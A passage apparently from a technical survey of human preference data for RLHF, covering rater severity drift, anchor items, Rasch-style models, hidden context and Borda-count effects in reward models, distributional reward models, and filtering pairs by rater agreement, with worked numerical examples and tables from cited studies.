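| Who is rating | Newcomers differ from the others by a steady gap | Each rater's answers stay the same |
| The guidelines | The gap may stay the same | Everyone's answers change from a known date |
| The responses or prompts | The gap stays the same | Nobody's answers change |

Some projects change their guidelines partway through, as HelpSteer2 did and as typically happens in the first weeks of a vendor contract. If nobody records the date of such a change, its effect looks just like drift in the whole pool of raters.

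A small change in wording can also affect some criteria more than others. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on an AI judge, a model that scores other models' responses. The new instructions told the judge to save the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average helpfulness score for HelpSteer2 responses fell by 0.152, while its average verbosity score rose by 0.025. People might react differently to the same instructions, but developers can't assume that stricter instructions will lower every score equally.

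### Overlapping ratings

Suppose Ines scores a batch of model responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and her scores average 7.0. The model then improves, and the second batch would average 7.5 by her standard. Paul, who is one point stricter, joins and scores half of this batch. Her half averages 7.5 and his averages 6.5, so the raw average is still 7.0 and the model seems not to have improved.

If Ines and Paul both score 40 of the same responses, the developer can see that Paul's scores are about a point lower. Adding a point to each of his scores brings the average to 7.5 and recovers the improvement. This correction is inexact because the gap is estimated from only 40 responses. If the gap varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate of the average gap is accurate to within about half a point either way. Because Paul scored only half the batch, the error in the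 corrected average is half as large.

If Paul chose between pairs of responses instead, his strictness would cancel out, but a different reading of "better" would still shift the results.

### An AI interviewer that seemed not to improve

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found nearly the same pattern in real scores. They studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine aspects of quality, such as latency, speech pacing and conversation structure. The reviewers were evaluating a deployed product, and the study contains no preference data for training a model.

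Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until May 21. Reviewer B then took on about half of each batch and gave overall scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the reviewers and smoothing out noise between batches, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to August 10.

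The date of an interview explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

Reviewer B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A on latency but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and reported fewer critical failures than A. A single correction for strictness would therefore have distorted some of the nine scores. The reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed well on events, such as whether the video froze. It is unclear from this pattern whether B had a higher standard for latency or a different idea of what counted as a delay.

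The adjustment assumes that the firm assigned recordings without regard to their difficulty, since the reviewers scored different recordings from the same batches, and that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. Across the nine batches they shared, the gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01). Constant severity is therefore only an approximation, but it is a reasonable one for the overall trend, because the gap didn't steadily widen or narrow and A's scores, taken alone, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month.

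Neither check would detect a change that both reviewers shared, as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge. Such a change could have contributed to the largest jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of May 21 and June 1. No recorded update of the agent explains the jump. Zhang and Esposito suggest an unrecorded update, a change by the vendor to the underlying model, or a different mix of interviews. But the jump also came just after B and a third reviewer had joined. If the reviewers had started discussing their ratings, A and B could both have become more lenient. A change in A alone is unlikely, because the gap between A and B narrowed slightly over those days.

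Support tickets provide some outside evidence that the improvement was real. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Job candidates file these tickets, so a change in the reviewers' standards can't explain the fall. But the tickets can't show how much of the 0.53 improvement was real, and the mix of candidates also changed over the summer, with fewer coming through referrals.

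### When all the raters change together

Suppose the model improves again and Ines and Paul's third batch is worth 8.0, but both raters have become half a point stricter. Ines averages 7.5 and Paul 6.5. The gap between them is still one point, so the overlap correction again gives 7.5, which doesn't show the improvement.

To detect drift, the developer needs anchor items, a fixed set that raters score again at intervals. Suppose Ines's average score for 20 anchor responses has fallen from 7.0 to 6.5 since the project began, and Paul's has fallen from 6.0 to 5.5. Because the responses are the same, the half-point drop comes from a change in the raters. Adding half a point to the third batch's score corrects it to 8.0.

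That correction works only if the raters became stricter about all answers by the same amount. Suppose half of the anchors are long, half are short, and their average score fell by half a point. Both halves might have fallen by half a point. But if Ines and Paul had started to regard long answers as padded, the long anchors might have fallen by a full point and the short ones not at all. If 80% of the new batch were long, its average would then have dropped by 0.8, and adding 0.5 would not be enough. Anchors therefore need to vary in the features that raters would score differently if their reading of the question changed, such as length, caution and tone.

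For preference labels, the anchors are fixed pairs of responses. Ruth, who read the question as favoring length, chose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 73% of the time. If length stopped mattering to her, that rate would fall to 50%. With 20 such pairs at each date, an ordinary significance test would miss the change about two times in three. With 80 pairs, it would usually detect the change. Changes across the whole pool of raters are easier to detect because the developer can combine everyone's answers.

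Li tested how many anchors an AI judge needs, using HelpSteer2 responses that people had already scored. The judge scored a stream of 1,200 responses, and after the first 300 Li replaced it with a newer, slightly more lenient version. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored at every 20th position, the test caught the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a re-score at every fifth position, it caught the change in every run.

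Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely, because each check has a small chance of error and those chances add up. When Li applied an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own test, which allows for continuous checking, did so in about 3% of runs. A developer who watches human raters on a dashboard would face the same problem.

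### Why anchors wear out

Unlike an AI judge, which can score an anchor without remembering it, a person may recognize the anchor and repeat the old answer. The anchor's ratings then look stable even though the rater's judgment of new responses has changed. A rater who realizes that an item is a test may also take more care over it. Developers can hide anchors among ordinary items and leave long gaps between repeats, but raters may still recognize a memorable response.

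Anchors also go out of date. A response that names the current president can become wrong after an election, and one that seemed impressive in 2024 may look clumsy to a rater who has since read thousands of better ones. In the second case, the score falls because the rater's expectations have risen, and the developer has to decide whether to treat that as an error. If "helpful" means helpful compared with what users can now get, the lower score is right. Li makes the related point that if the standard behind the original human scores has changed, a gap between the judge and the anchors no longer shows that the judge drifted, and the developer needs new anchors.

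One way to refresh them is to replace a few at a time, so that each new set shares items with the last. Each link between consecutive sets adds some error. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 points, a comparison of the first and fifth sets, which are four links apart, has a standard error of 0.2. Another option is to keep an old model unchanged and have it answer new prompts of the same kind. Raters can't remember responses they have never seen, and the average quality should stay roughly constant, though raters' raised expectations would still affect the scores.

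### Severity that changes from day to day

Statisticians can also drop the assumption of constant severity. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, extends the Rasch model used to correct scores for strictness. Leaving out a scaling constant, the version for a single criterion is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ_t − τ_k

ρ_t ~ Normal(ρ_(t−1), σ)

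As before, θ is the quality of the response and τ_k is the threshold for the step up to score k. Severity ρ_t now has a value for each period t, such as a day. In the second line, each period's severity equals the previous period's plus a random change with standard deviation σ. Each rater has their own σ, which is near zero for a steady rater and large for one who drifts a lot.

Linking the days helps when there are few ratings per day, because the model can use ratings from neighboring days. In simulations with two raters per essay, the typical error in the estimated severities was 0.28 when the model linked the days and 0.40 when it treated every day as unrelated. When every rater scored every essay, the errors were 0.17 and 0.24.

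The model still can't detect drift shared by all raters unless something links the periods, such as items rated in more than one of them. In Uto's experiment with real essays, ten raters each scored the same 134 essays over four days in different random orders, so different raters could score the same essay on different days. A preference project usually sends raters new responses every week, so adding the same number to every rater's severity and every response's quality in one week leaves θ − ρ_t unchanged. The model fits the ratings equally well either way, and any estimate of shared drift depends on its built-in assumptions. Repeating anchors from week to week removes the ambiguity.

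A rater's overall severity reflects only part of how they interpret the question. Uto describes an earlier model, by Hoskens and Wilson, that gives each rater a separate severity for every criterion in every period. It could detect that a rater had become stricter about accuracy and more lenient about tone, which is closer to a change in interpretation, but it needs many more ratings.

Raters may also be affected by the order of the items. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous item, since an ordinary response may look worse after an excellent one. They also let raters become better or worse at telling items apart over time. They tested the model on 100 people who each rated ten smells for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. Raters distinguished between the smells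 more sharply as they gained practice, up to about the eighth or ninth smell. But adding the effects of order improved the model's fit by only about 14 points on a standard measure, after terms for how particular raters reacted to particular smells, and for how each smell varied from one quality to another, had improved it by about 1,500.

### How much do raters change?

Separating drift from ordinary inconsistency requires repeat ratings after both short and long intervals. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some images after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The researchers see signs that the rater had become more critical, though the overall distributions of scores were similar. To tell how much of the disagreement was drift, they would also need repeats a few days apart. A kappa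 of 0.55 for those repeats would mean that the rater's scoring changed little over the next six months, while 0.80 would mean that it changed a good deal.

Repeated items are more informative when there is also a record of when each rater worked. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those it gave to each of two raters. One rater gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the other did so on 67. One rater's use of the label "annoying" for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, completed on a different day, but was steady within each batch. This suggests that the rater's standard changed between the two days. The repeats can't settle whether it did, because only two of that rater's 80 changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it. The items came in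 random order, so a stricter day would affect all kinds of paper alike and mostly preserve comparisons between them.

Changes within a single session may reflect attention more than interpretation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses labels from crowdworkers who each labeled 200 pictures of objects such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One worker was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The correct labels stay the same throughout a session, so fatigue is a likelier cause than a new interpretation. Preference labels can't be checked against correct answers, so the same decline could look like a change of mind.

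Limited evidence suggests that preference ratings drift little within a session. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of text and audio, people worked faster as they went on but their ratings stayed stable. The researchers say no earlier study had examined how time on task affects preference ratings.

The best evidence on how a whole pool of raters changes over years comes from language testing. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* covers 104 raters and 59,899 candidates in Finnish speaking tests between 2009 and 2019. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Changes of lead examiner, and the choice between remote and on-site work and training, could also influence their ratings. This suggests that raters who share a supervisor and a routine can drift together, which overlap can't reveal. Preference raters may have less stable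 teams and less training, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

### Why would a reading change?

Raters may work out what they are looking for only by rating. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who graded model outputs in order to build automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add and revise criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Unlike these practitioners, paid raters usually can't choose their own criteria, but written guidelines still leave gaps that they have to fill. If this is the main cause of drift in interpretation, answers should change most at the start and then settle. Discarding more of the early batches, as buyers do, would then remove some of the affected answers.

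A concept can also widen when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ranged from blue to purple. When the researchers showed fewer blue dots, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. With the dots, this happened even when the researchers had warned people about it. People also began to judge more faces as threatening and more research proposals as unethical when clear examples became rare.

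As models improve, raters who screen for harm could react in the same way. If clearly harmful responses become rare, raters may start to mark milder ones as harmful, and the measured rate of harm would fall more slowly than the true rate. None of the studies above tested this on AI responses. Asking raters to choose the less harmful of two responses should be less vulnerable to this drift, because it doesn't require a fixed boundary between harmful and harmless.

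Anchors could interfere with this effect. Suppose 2% of ordinary responses are harmful, and the developer adds clearly harmful anchors until they make up 5% of everything the raters see. About 7% of what the raters see is now harmful, which might prevent the drift the anchors were meant to measure, at least while the anchors remain in use.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose strain as a further cause. They suggest that raters who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If strain affects a share f of the labels and raises the chance of choosing such a response by δ, the average preference for it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in favor of the supportive response. Collecting more labels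 under the same conditions would measure this shift more precisely but would not reduce it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they report no results, and their numbers are only illustrations. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. It is unknown whether preference raters have similar experiences, or whether this changes their choices. They plan a pilot that would look for signs of the effect in models' responses, but they accept that it couldn't show that raters' strain was the cause. Showing that would require records of individual raters or a controlled experiment.

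If seeing sensitive prompts changes how raters interpret the question, their recorded preferences should change as they see more of these prompts, mostly on emotional topics, and raters under the same conditions should change together. A new rubric could also make everyone change at once, so the analysis would have to account for the date it was introduced. Preferences that stayed stable over time, after allowing for topic, model version and rubric, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

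### What preference projects publish

Preference projects have made very little long-run data on drift public. None of the studies above followed a pool of preference raters for months with anchors. The more widely used RLHF datasets have no repeated items or timing information, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, say that timestamps are often available, but find that rater identifiers are less reliably included and that records of breaks, workload and earlier material are usually missing.

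Timestamps alone can show when preferences shifted, but not whether the cause was a change in the raters, the guidelines or the responses. To identify the cause, outsiders would need an anonymous rater ID, a date and a guideline version for each label, along with a set of anchor pairs that raters judged throughout the project.

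## What does a model learn when raters answered different questions?

A reward model usually gets a prompt, two responses and a label, but no information about who the rater was, when they answered or how they read the question. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input. Some hidden context does little harm because it works like random error, but different readings of the question can change which response the model learns to favor.

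### Why mistakes average out and readings don't

If every rater prefers response A to response B but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, A gets 90% of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 2.2 points. The mistakes shrink A's lead but don't put B ahead, and more labels make the order more certain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every response, the reward model ranks the responses by their average value to the raters.

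Different readings don't meet that condition, because they help some responses and hurt others. Raters who take "helpful" to mean informative favor a long response, while those who want something quick mark it down. This happens with each long response, so the effects don't cancel as labels accumulate.

### How the less popular response can win

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of the vote against each rival.

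Suppose raters compare a full guide (A), a checklist of the main steps (B) and a vague paragraph (C). Sixty percent of the raters take "helpful" to mean "complete" and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% take it to mean "quick to use" and rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full guide | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
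| B: checklist | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C: vague paragraph | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score.

This happens because training raises a response's score while it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it while it wins less often. The scores stop changing when each response's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. A higher score means a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual totals. In this example, C gets 0, A gets 1.24 and B gets 1.55. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B, but 60% do, and no set of scores could reproduce all three comparisons.

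If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have won by 0.4 points with the same raters and the same readings of the question. With C included, and A and B equally common, A comes first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the responses. The winner therefore depends partly on what else the developer's models happened to generate.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the response most raters chose has the higher Borda count. But a neural network generalizes between prompts, so comparisons of guides with checklists on one topic could combine with comparisons of checklists with vague paragraphs on another, much as they do in the example.

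Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization also favors responses in order of Borda count. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher, even with unlimited labels.

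In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Because the labels don't record how strong each preference is, medium summaries win by about 50.3% to 49.7% against either long or short ones, though no group likes them much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more serious case, an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, although the information matters far more to the students who need it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of responses from comparisons alone.

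Whether B should win depends on what the developer meant by "helpful", which the labels don't show. If both readings are legitimate, B is a reasonable compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice. If the developer meant "complete", A was the right answer and lost because the other 40% of raters read the word differently.

### Small leads and one-sided models

The final stage of training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. In theory, the language model that best balances a high score against the penalty for moving away from its starting point satisfies

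P(B)/P(A) = starting ratio × e^((r(B) − r(A))/λ)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model will generate each response, r is the reward model's score, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the example, B scores about 0.3 points higher than A. If λ is 0.1, training makes B about 20 times as likely relative to A as it was before. A model that started with equal numbers of full guides and checklists would then produce about one full guide for every 20 checklists, even though raters favored A by 60 to 40.

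### A test with two known questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where raters had answered different questions. Some had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves, without including which question the rater had answered.

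They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

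The combined model was worse than the helpful model at judging helpfulness and much worse than the harmless model at resisting jailbreaks. It had learned a mixture that matched neither question. The two halves of the data contain different kinds of prompts, so the model could partly infer which question applied. It couldn't infer this from the prompts if raters read the same question differently on the same kind of prompt.

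The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, and used them to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the text rather than from hidden context. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpful half, 77% in the harmless half and 53% in the combined data. A developer could treat a low percentage as a warning that raters read the question differently or hold different values.

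### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement between raters who had all received the same instructions. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets where they had traced most disagreements to style and unclear prompts. They trained some models on the majority label, as developers usually do, and others on every rater's label as a separate example. They then tested each model on 500 new pairs.

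Training on all the labels made the models less confident on every kind of pair and didn't help them identify the pairs that divided people. When no MultiPref rater had rejected the majority's choice, the average probability for the chosen response fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with all labels. For pairs that most raters had called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

A second type of reward model predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly. With majority labels, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 when raters diverged, but it was larger, at 1.34, when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

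When raters are divided over two responses, a reward model that gives each response a single score can only put the two scores close together, which is also how it represents two responses that everyone finds equally good.

### Predicting the spread

A distributional reward model predicts how much raters will differ about a response as well as how good they will find it on average. In the simplest version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

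P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Two responses with equal means are probably both acceptable if their spreads are small, and probably divisive if their spreads are large.

Zhang and colleagues improved on the training method that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. Their version distinguishes ties, slight preferences and strong preferences, and fits the share of raters who gave each answer. It also accounts for a rater's tendency to judge two similar responses alike. For HelpSteer2 they built another model, which predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

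Each model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well it detects divided pairs. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
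|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved detection by about 0.16 in each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts, so disagreement keeps it well below 100%. Detection is still weak, since even the best model rates the agreed pair as more divisive about 35% of the time.

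Part of the difficulty is that comparisons contain little information about how much each response's scores vary. If 76% of raters prefer A to B, A's average score could be one point higher, with a standard deviation of one for each response, or two points higher, with a standard deviation of two. Both cases give the same probability of preferring A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra labels for each response can resolve this ambiguity. One records whether the response meets a low standard of quality, and the other whether it meets a high one.

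For example, suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low standard and 50% place it above the high one, its score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% place it above the low standard, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The method improved results on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the extra labels in these experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so it is less clear that the estimated spread reflects disagreement among people.

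A developer may be able to learn how raters split without having several raters judge each pair. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), AI judges learned to predict the probability that a rater would choose a response. The reward for a prediction p was 1 − (p − y)², with y equal to 1 if the rater chose the response and 0 otherwise. If 60% of raters choose it, the reward averages 0.76 for predicting 0.6 and 0.60 for predicting 1. The average reward is highest when the judge predicts the true share.

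Training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better predictions than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, although the two runs also used different training methods. The labels came from a Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas, and real raters may disagree in ways that are harder to predict.

The splits on individual pairs still don't show which raters disagree with each other. Suppose raters split evenly between a long and a short response on two prompts. Half might choose the long response both times and half the short one, or every rater might choose a long response once and a short one once. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same splits. They therefore train a small set of reward models so that the share of models favoring each response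 matches the share of raters who favor it, without claiming that any one model represents a real group.

Rater IDs supply some of the missing information. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can partly correct direct preference optimization by matching each label with another from the same rater, which helps estimate how much raters differ. IDs also let developers correct for individual raters.

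### Training only on pairs that raters agree on

A simpler remedy is to discard the pairs raters disagreed on, but this didn't produce the best reward model in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023). The study built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from comparisons of summaries in an early OpenAI project: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

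The reward model trained on data with a range of rater agreement predicted new labels best, and the one trained on data with the lowest agreement did worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
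|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained on those pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. That fits the results for coherence and relevance, but not for factual consistency, where the high-agreement set did best. The differences may also be partly noise, since the random and range sets had nearly the same mix of agreement levels but correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 for factual consistency.

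Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about filtering in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They had 50 people compare each pair of short clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. From the first round of 200 pairs, they trained on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100.

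Performance is measured relative to training on the task's true reward. Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and about as well for running (1.01 against 1.08). Low-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks. The instructions described each movement, so raters had less room to interpret them differently than they do with a word like "helpful".

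*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a commercial chat system for social conversation. Three raters judged which of two responses was more engaging, and the developers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on all the labels, or on one random label per pair.

On unanimous pairs, the three versions of one type of reward model had accuracies of 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0%, up from 66.8% before training. On single random labels, training appeared to achieve almost nothing, with accuracies of 58.9% to 60.2% compared with 59.0% before. The choice of test data therefore affected measured accuracy far more than the choice of training data did. The developers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than engagement does.

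Testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out most of the cases where raters' readings of the question conflict, so a reward model that had learned only the most common reading could do very well on such a test.

Filtering can also strengthen a majority reading in the training data. In the guide and checklist example, if three random raters judge each pair, all three agree on A versus B only 28% of the time, and 77% of those unanimous verdicts favor A, compared with 60% of individual labels. The raters always agree on B versus C, so filtering keeps all of those comparisons. If the developer trains only on unanimous pairs, A moves from second place to first, about 0.3 points ahead of B. This helps if the developer meant "complete" but adds further error if the developer meant "quick to use".

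One theoretical argument supports relying on unanimous pairs. Shirali and colleagues consider a developer who knows every type of rater and gets a label from each type on every pair. They prove that a direct training method can then recover the average preference across types, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. This works because, under Bradley-Terry, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B depend on how strongly each type prefers A to B, summed across types. Ordinary filtering lacks this guarantee because all three raters on a panel may share the same reading.

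Removing careless labels is different from removing pairs on which raters disagree. In a simulation for *Users as Annotators* (2025), researchers estimated how attentive each user was and trained a model only on labels from the attentive ones. The model's average reward rose by more than 10%, despite the smaller dataset. However, only attention separated good labels from bad ones in the simulation, whereas real raters may be attentive and still misread the question.

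*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related method for real data, which uses two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. Many of the reversed labels were probably mistakes. But if the checkers shared the majority's reading of the question, they would also have approved of reversing labels from a careful minority.

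### Should a model preserve disagreement?

Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards responses that people find acceptable. In their Malaysian data, the first of the three responses was the most accepted on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. But at least two of the three raters accepted the first response on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. By this count, the third response was nearly as acceptable as the others, though it seldom won.

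The contrast is probably exaggerated. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses tied for first place and the researchers had to pick one winner, so some of the first response's lead may come from how they broke ties. All three raters accepted at least two responses on 21.5% of prompts, but this would happen on about 18% if raters accepted responses at random at the same overall rate.

Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. Such a model would give two equally accepted responses similar scores rather than discard one. More would be lost later, when training turns a small difference in score into a strong tendency to give one response. They are more persuasive about the question itself. If raters must choose one response, the data will always contain a winner, even when the raters would have been happy with either.

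If people agree about what the question means but want different things, there are good reasons to preserve the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose the model that suits them, or varying the answers in proportion to people's preferences. A user who likes short answers could then get them even if most raters preferred long ones.

Predicting the spread can also make a model more cautious. In the jailbreak test, Siththaranjan and colleagues had one of their distributional models rate each response by the low end of its predicted range of scores. The model then scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Helpful but harmful responses had a wide range because they did well on one question and badly on the other.

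The method worked because Anthropic wanted answers to both questions. It could backfire if one of the questions was a misreading. Suppose the developer wants responses that are easy to act on, and 60% of raters understand this and give a practical plan 5 out of 5. The other 40% think "helpful" means informative and give the plan 2. Everyone gives a bland response 3. The plan has the higher average, 3.8, but a model that judges by the low end of the range would choose the bland response. By preserving the raters' confusion, the developer would have trained the model to avoid the practical responses it wanted.

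*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly objects to keeping every label, because some disagreement is informative and some is only noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate the two by removing labels judged to be wrong and modeling the remaining variation. But it lets raters differ over whether the worse response is normal or bad only if they agree on which response is worse, and raters who interpret the question differently often disagree about that.

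Agreement among raters is also an unreliable sign of how strongly they feel. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement as evidence of a strong preference, which makes sense if they are all judging the same quality. But in the example of the guide and the checklist, raters could split 60–40 even if every one of them felt strongly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends checking the labels before deciding how to treat disagreement. A developer would remove inconsistent labels or give them less weight, and treat disagreement on the remaining items as genuine. This would not remove consistent misreadings, so the developer would also have to find out how each rater read the question, fit a separate reward model to each reading, and use only the models for the readings it intended.

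## Do clearer questions and guidelines help?

Developers can also address differences in how raters interpret the question before collecting labels, by changing what raters see. If a prompt doesn't say what the user needs, developers can add that context. They can define broad words like "helpful", and give raters a rule or a worked example for cases where two criteria conflict. Researchers have tested how added context affects human preference labels, and how definitions affect the way people sort texts into categories. They have hardly tested rules for conflicts.

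### Telling raters what the user needs

"Is coffee good for you?" has a different answer for a healthy student than for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used this example to explain why raters may judge responses to such prompts arbitrarily. Of the 3,580 prompts they took from five collections used to compare models, three language models all labeled 1,881 as needing more context.

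For each of these prompts, a model wrote roughly nine follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". The context consisted of one answer to each question. The 251 people who checked the questions and answers for 154 prompts judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

The researchers then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it, and in the third, the models also saw it before they responded. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair and condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Agreement is the average share of raters who gave the most common answer. A model wins an example when a majority of raters prefer it, and the remaining examples are ties.

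| Models compared | Who saw the context | Agreement | First model won | Second model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 70.7% | 40% | 49% |
| | Raters | 75.0% | 41% | 51% |
| | Raters and models | 76.0% | 53% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 66.0% | 59% | 38% |
| | Raters | 71.3% | 46% | 36% |
| | Raters and models | 74.7% | 56% | 24% |
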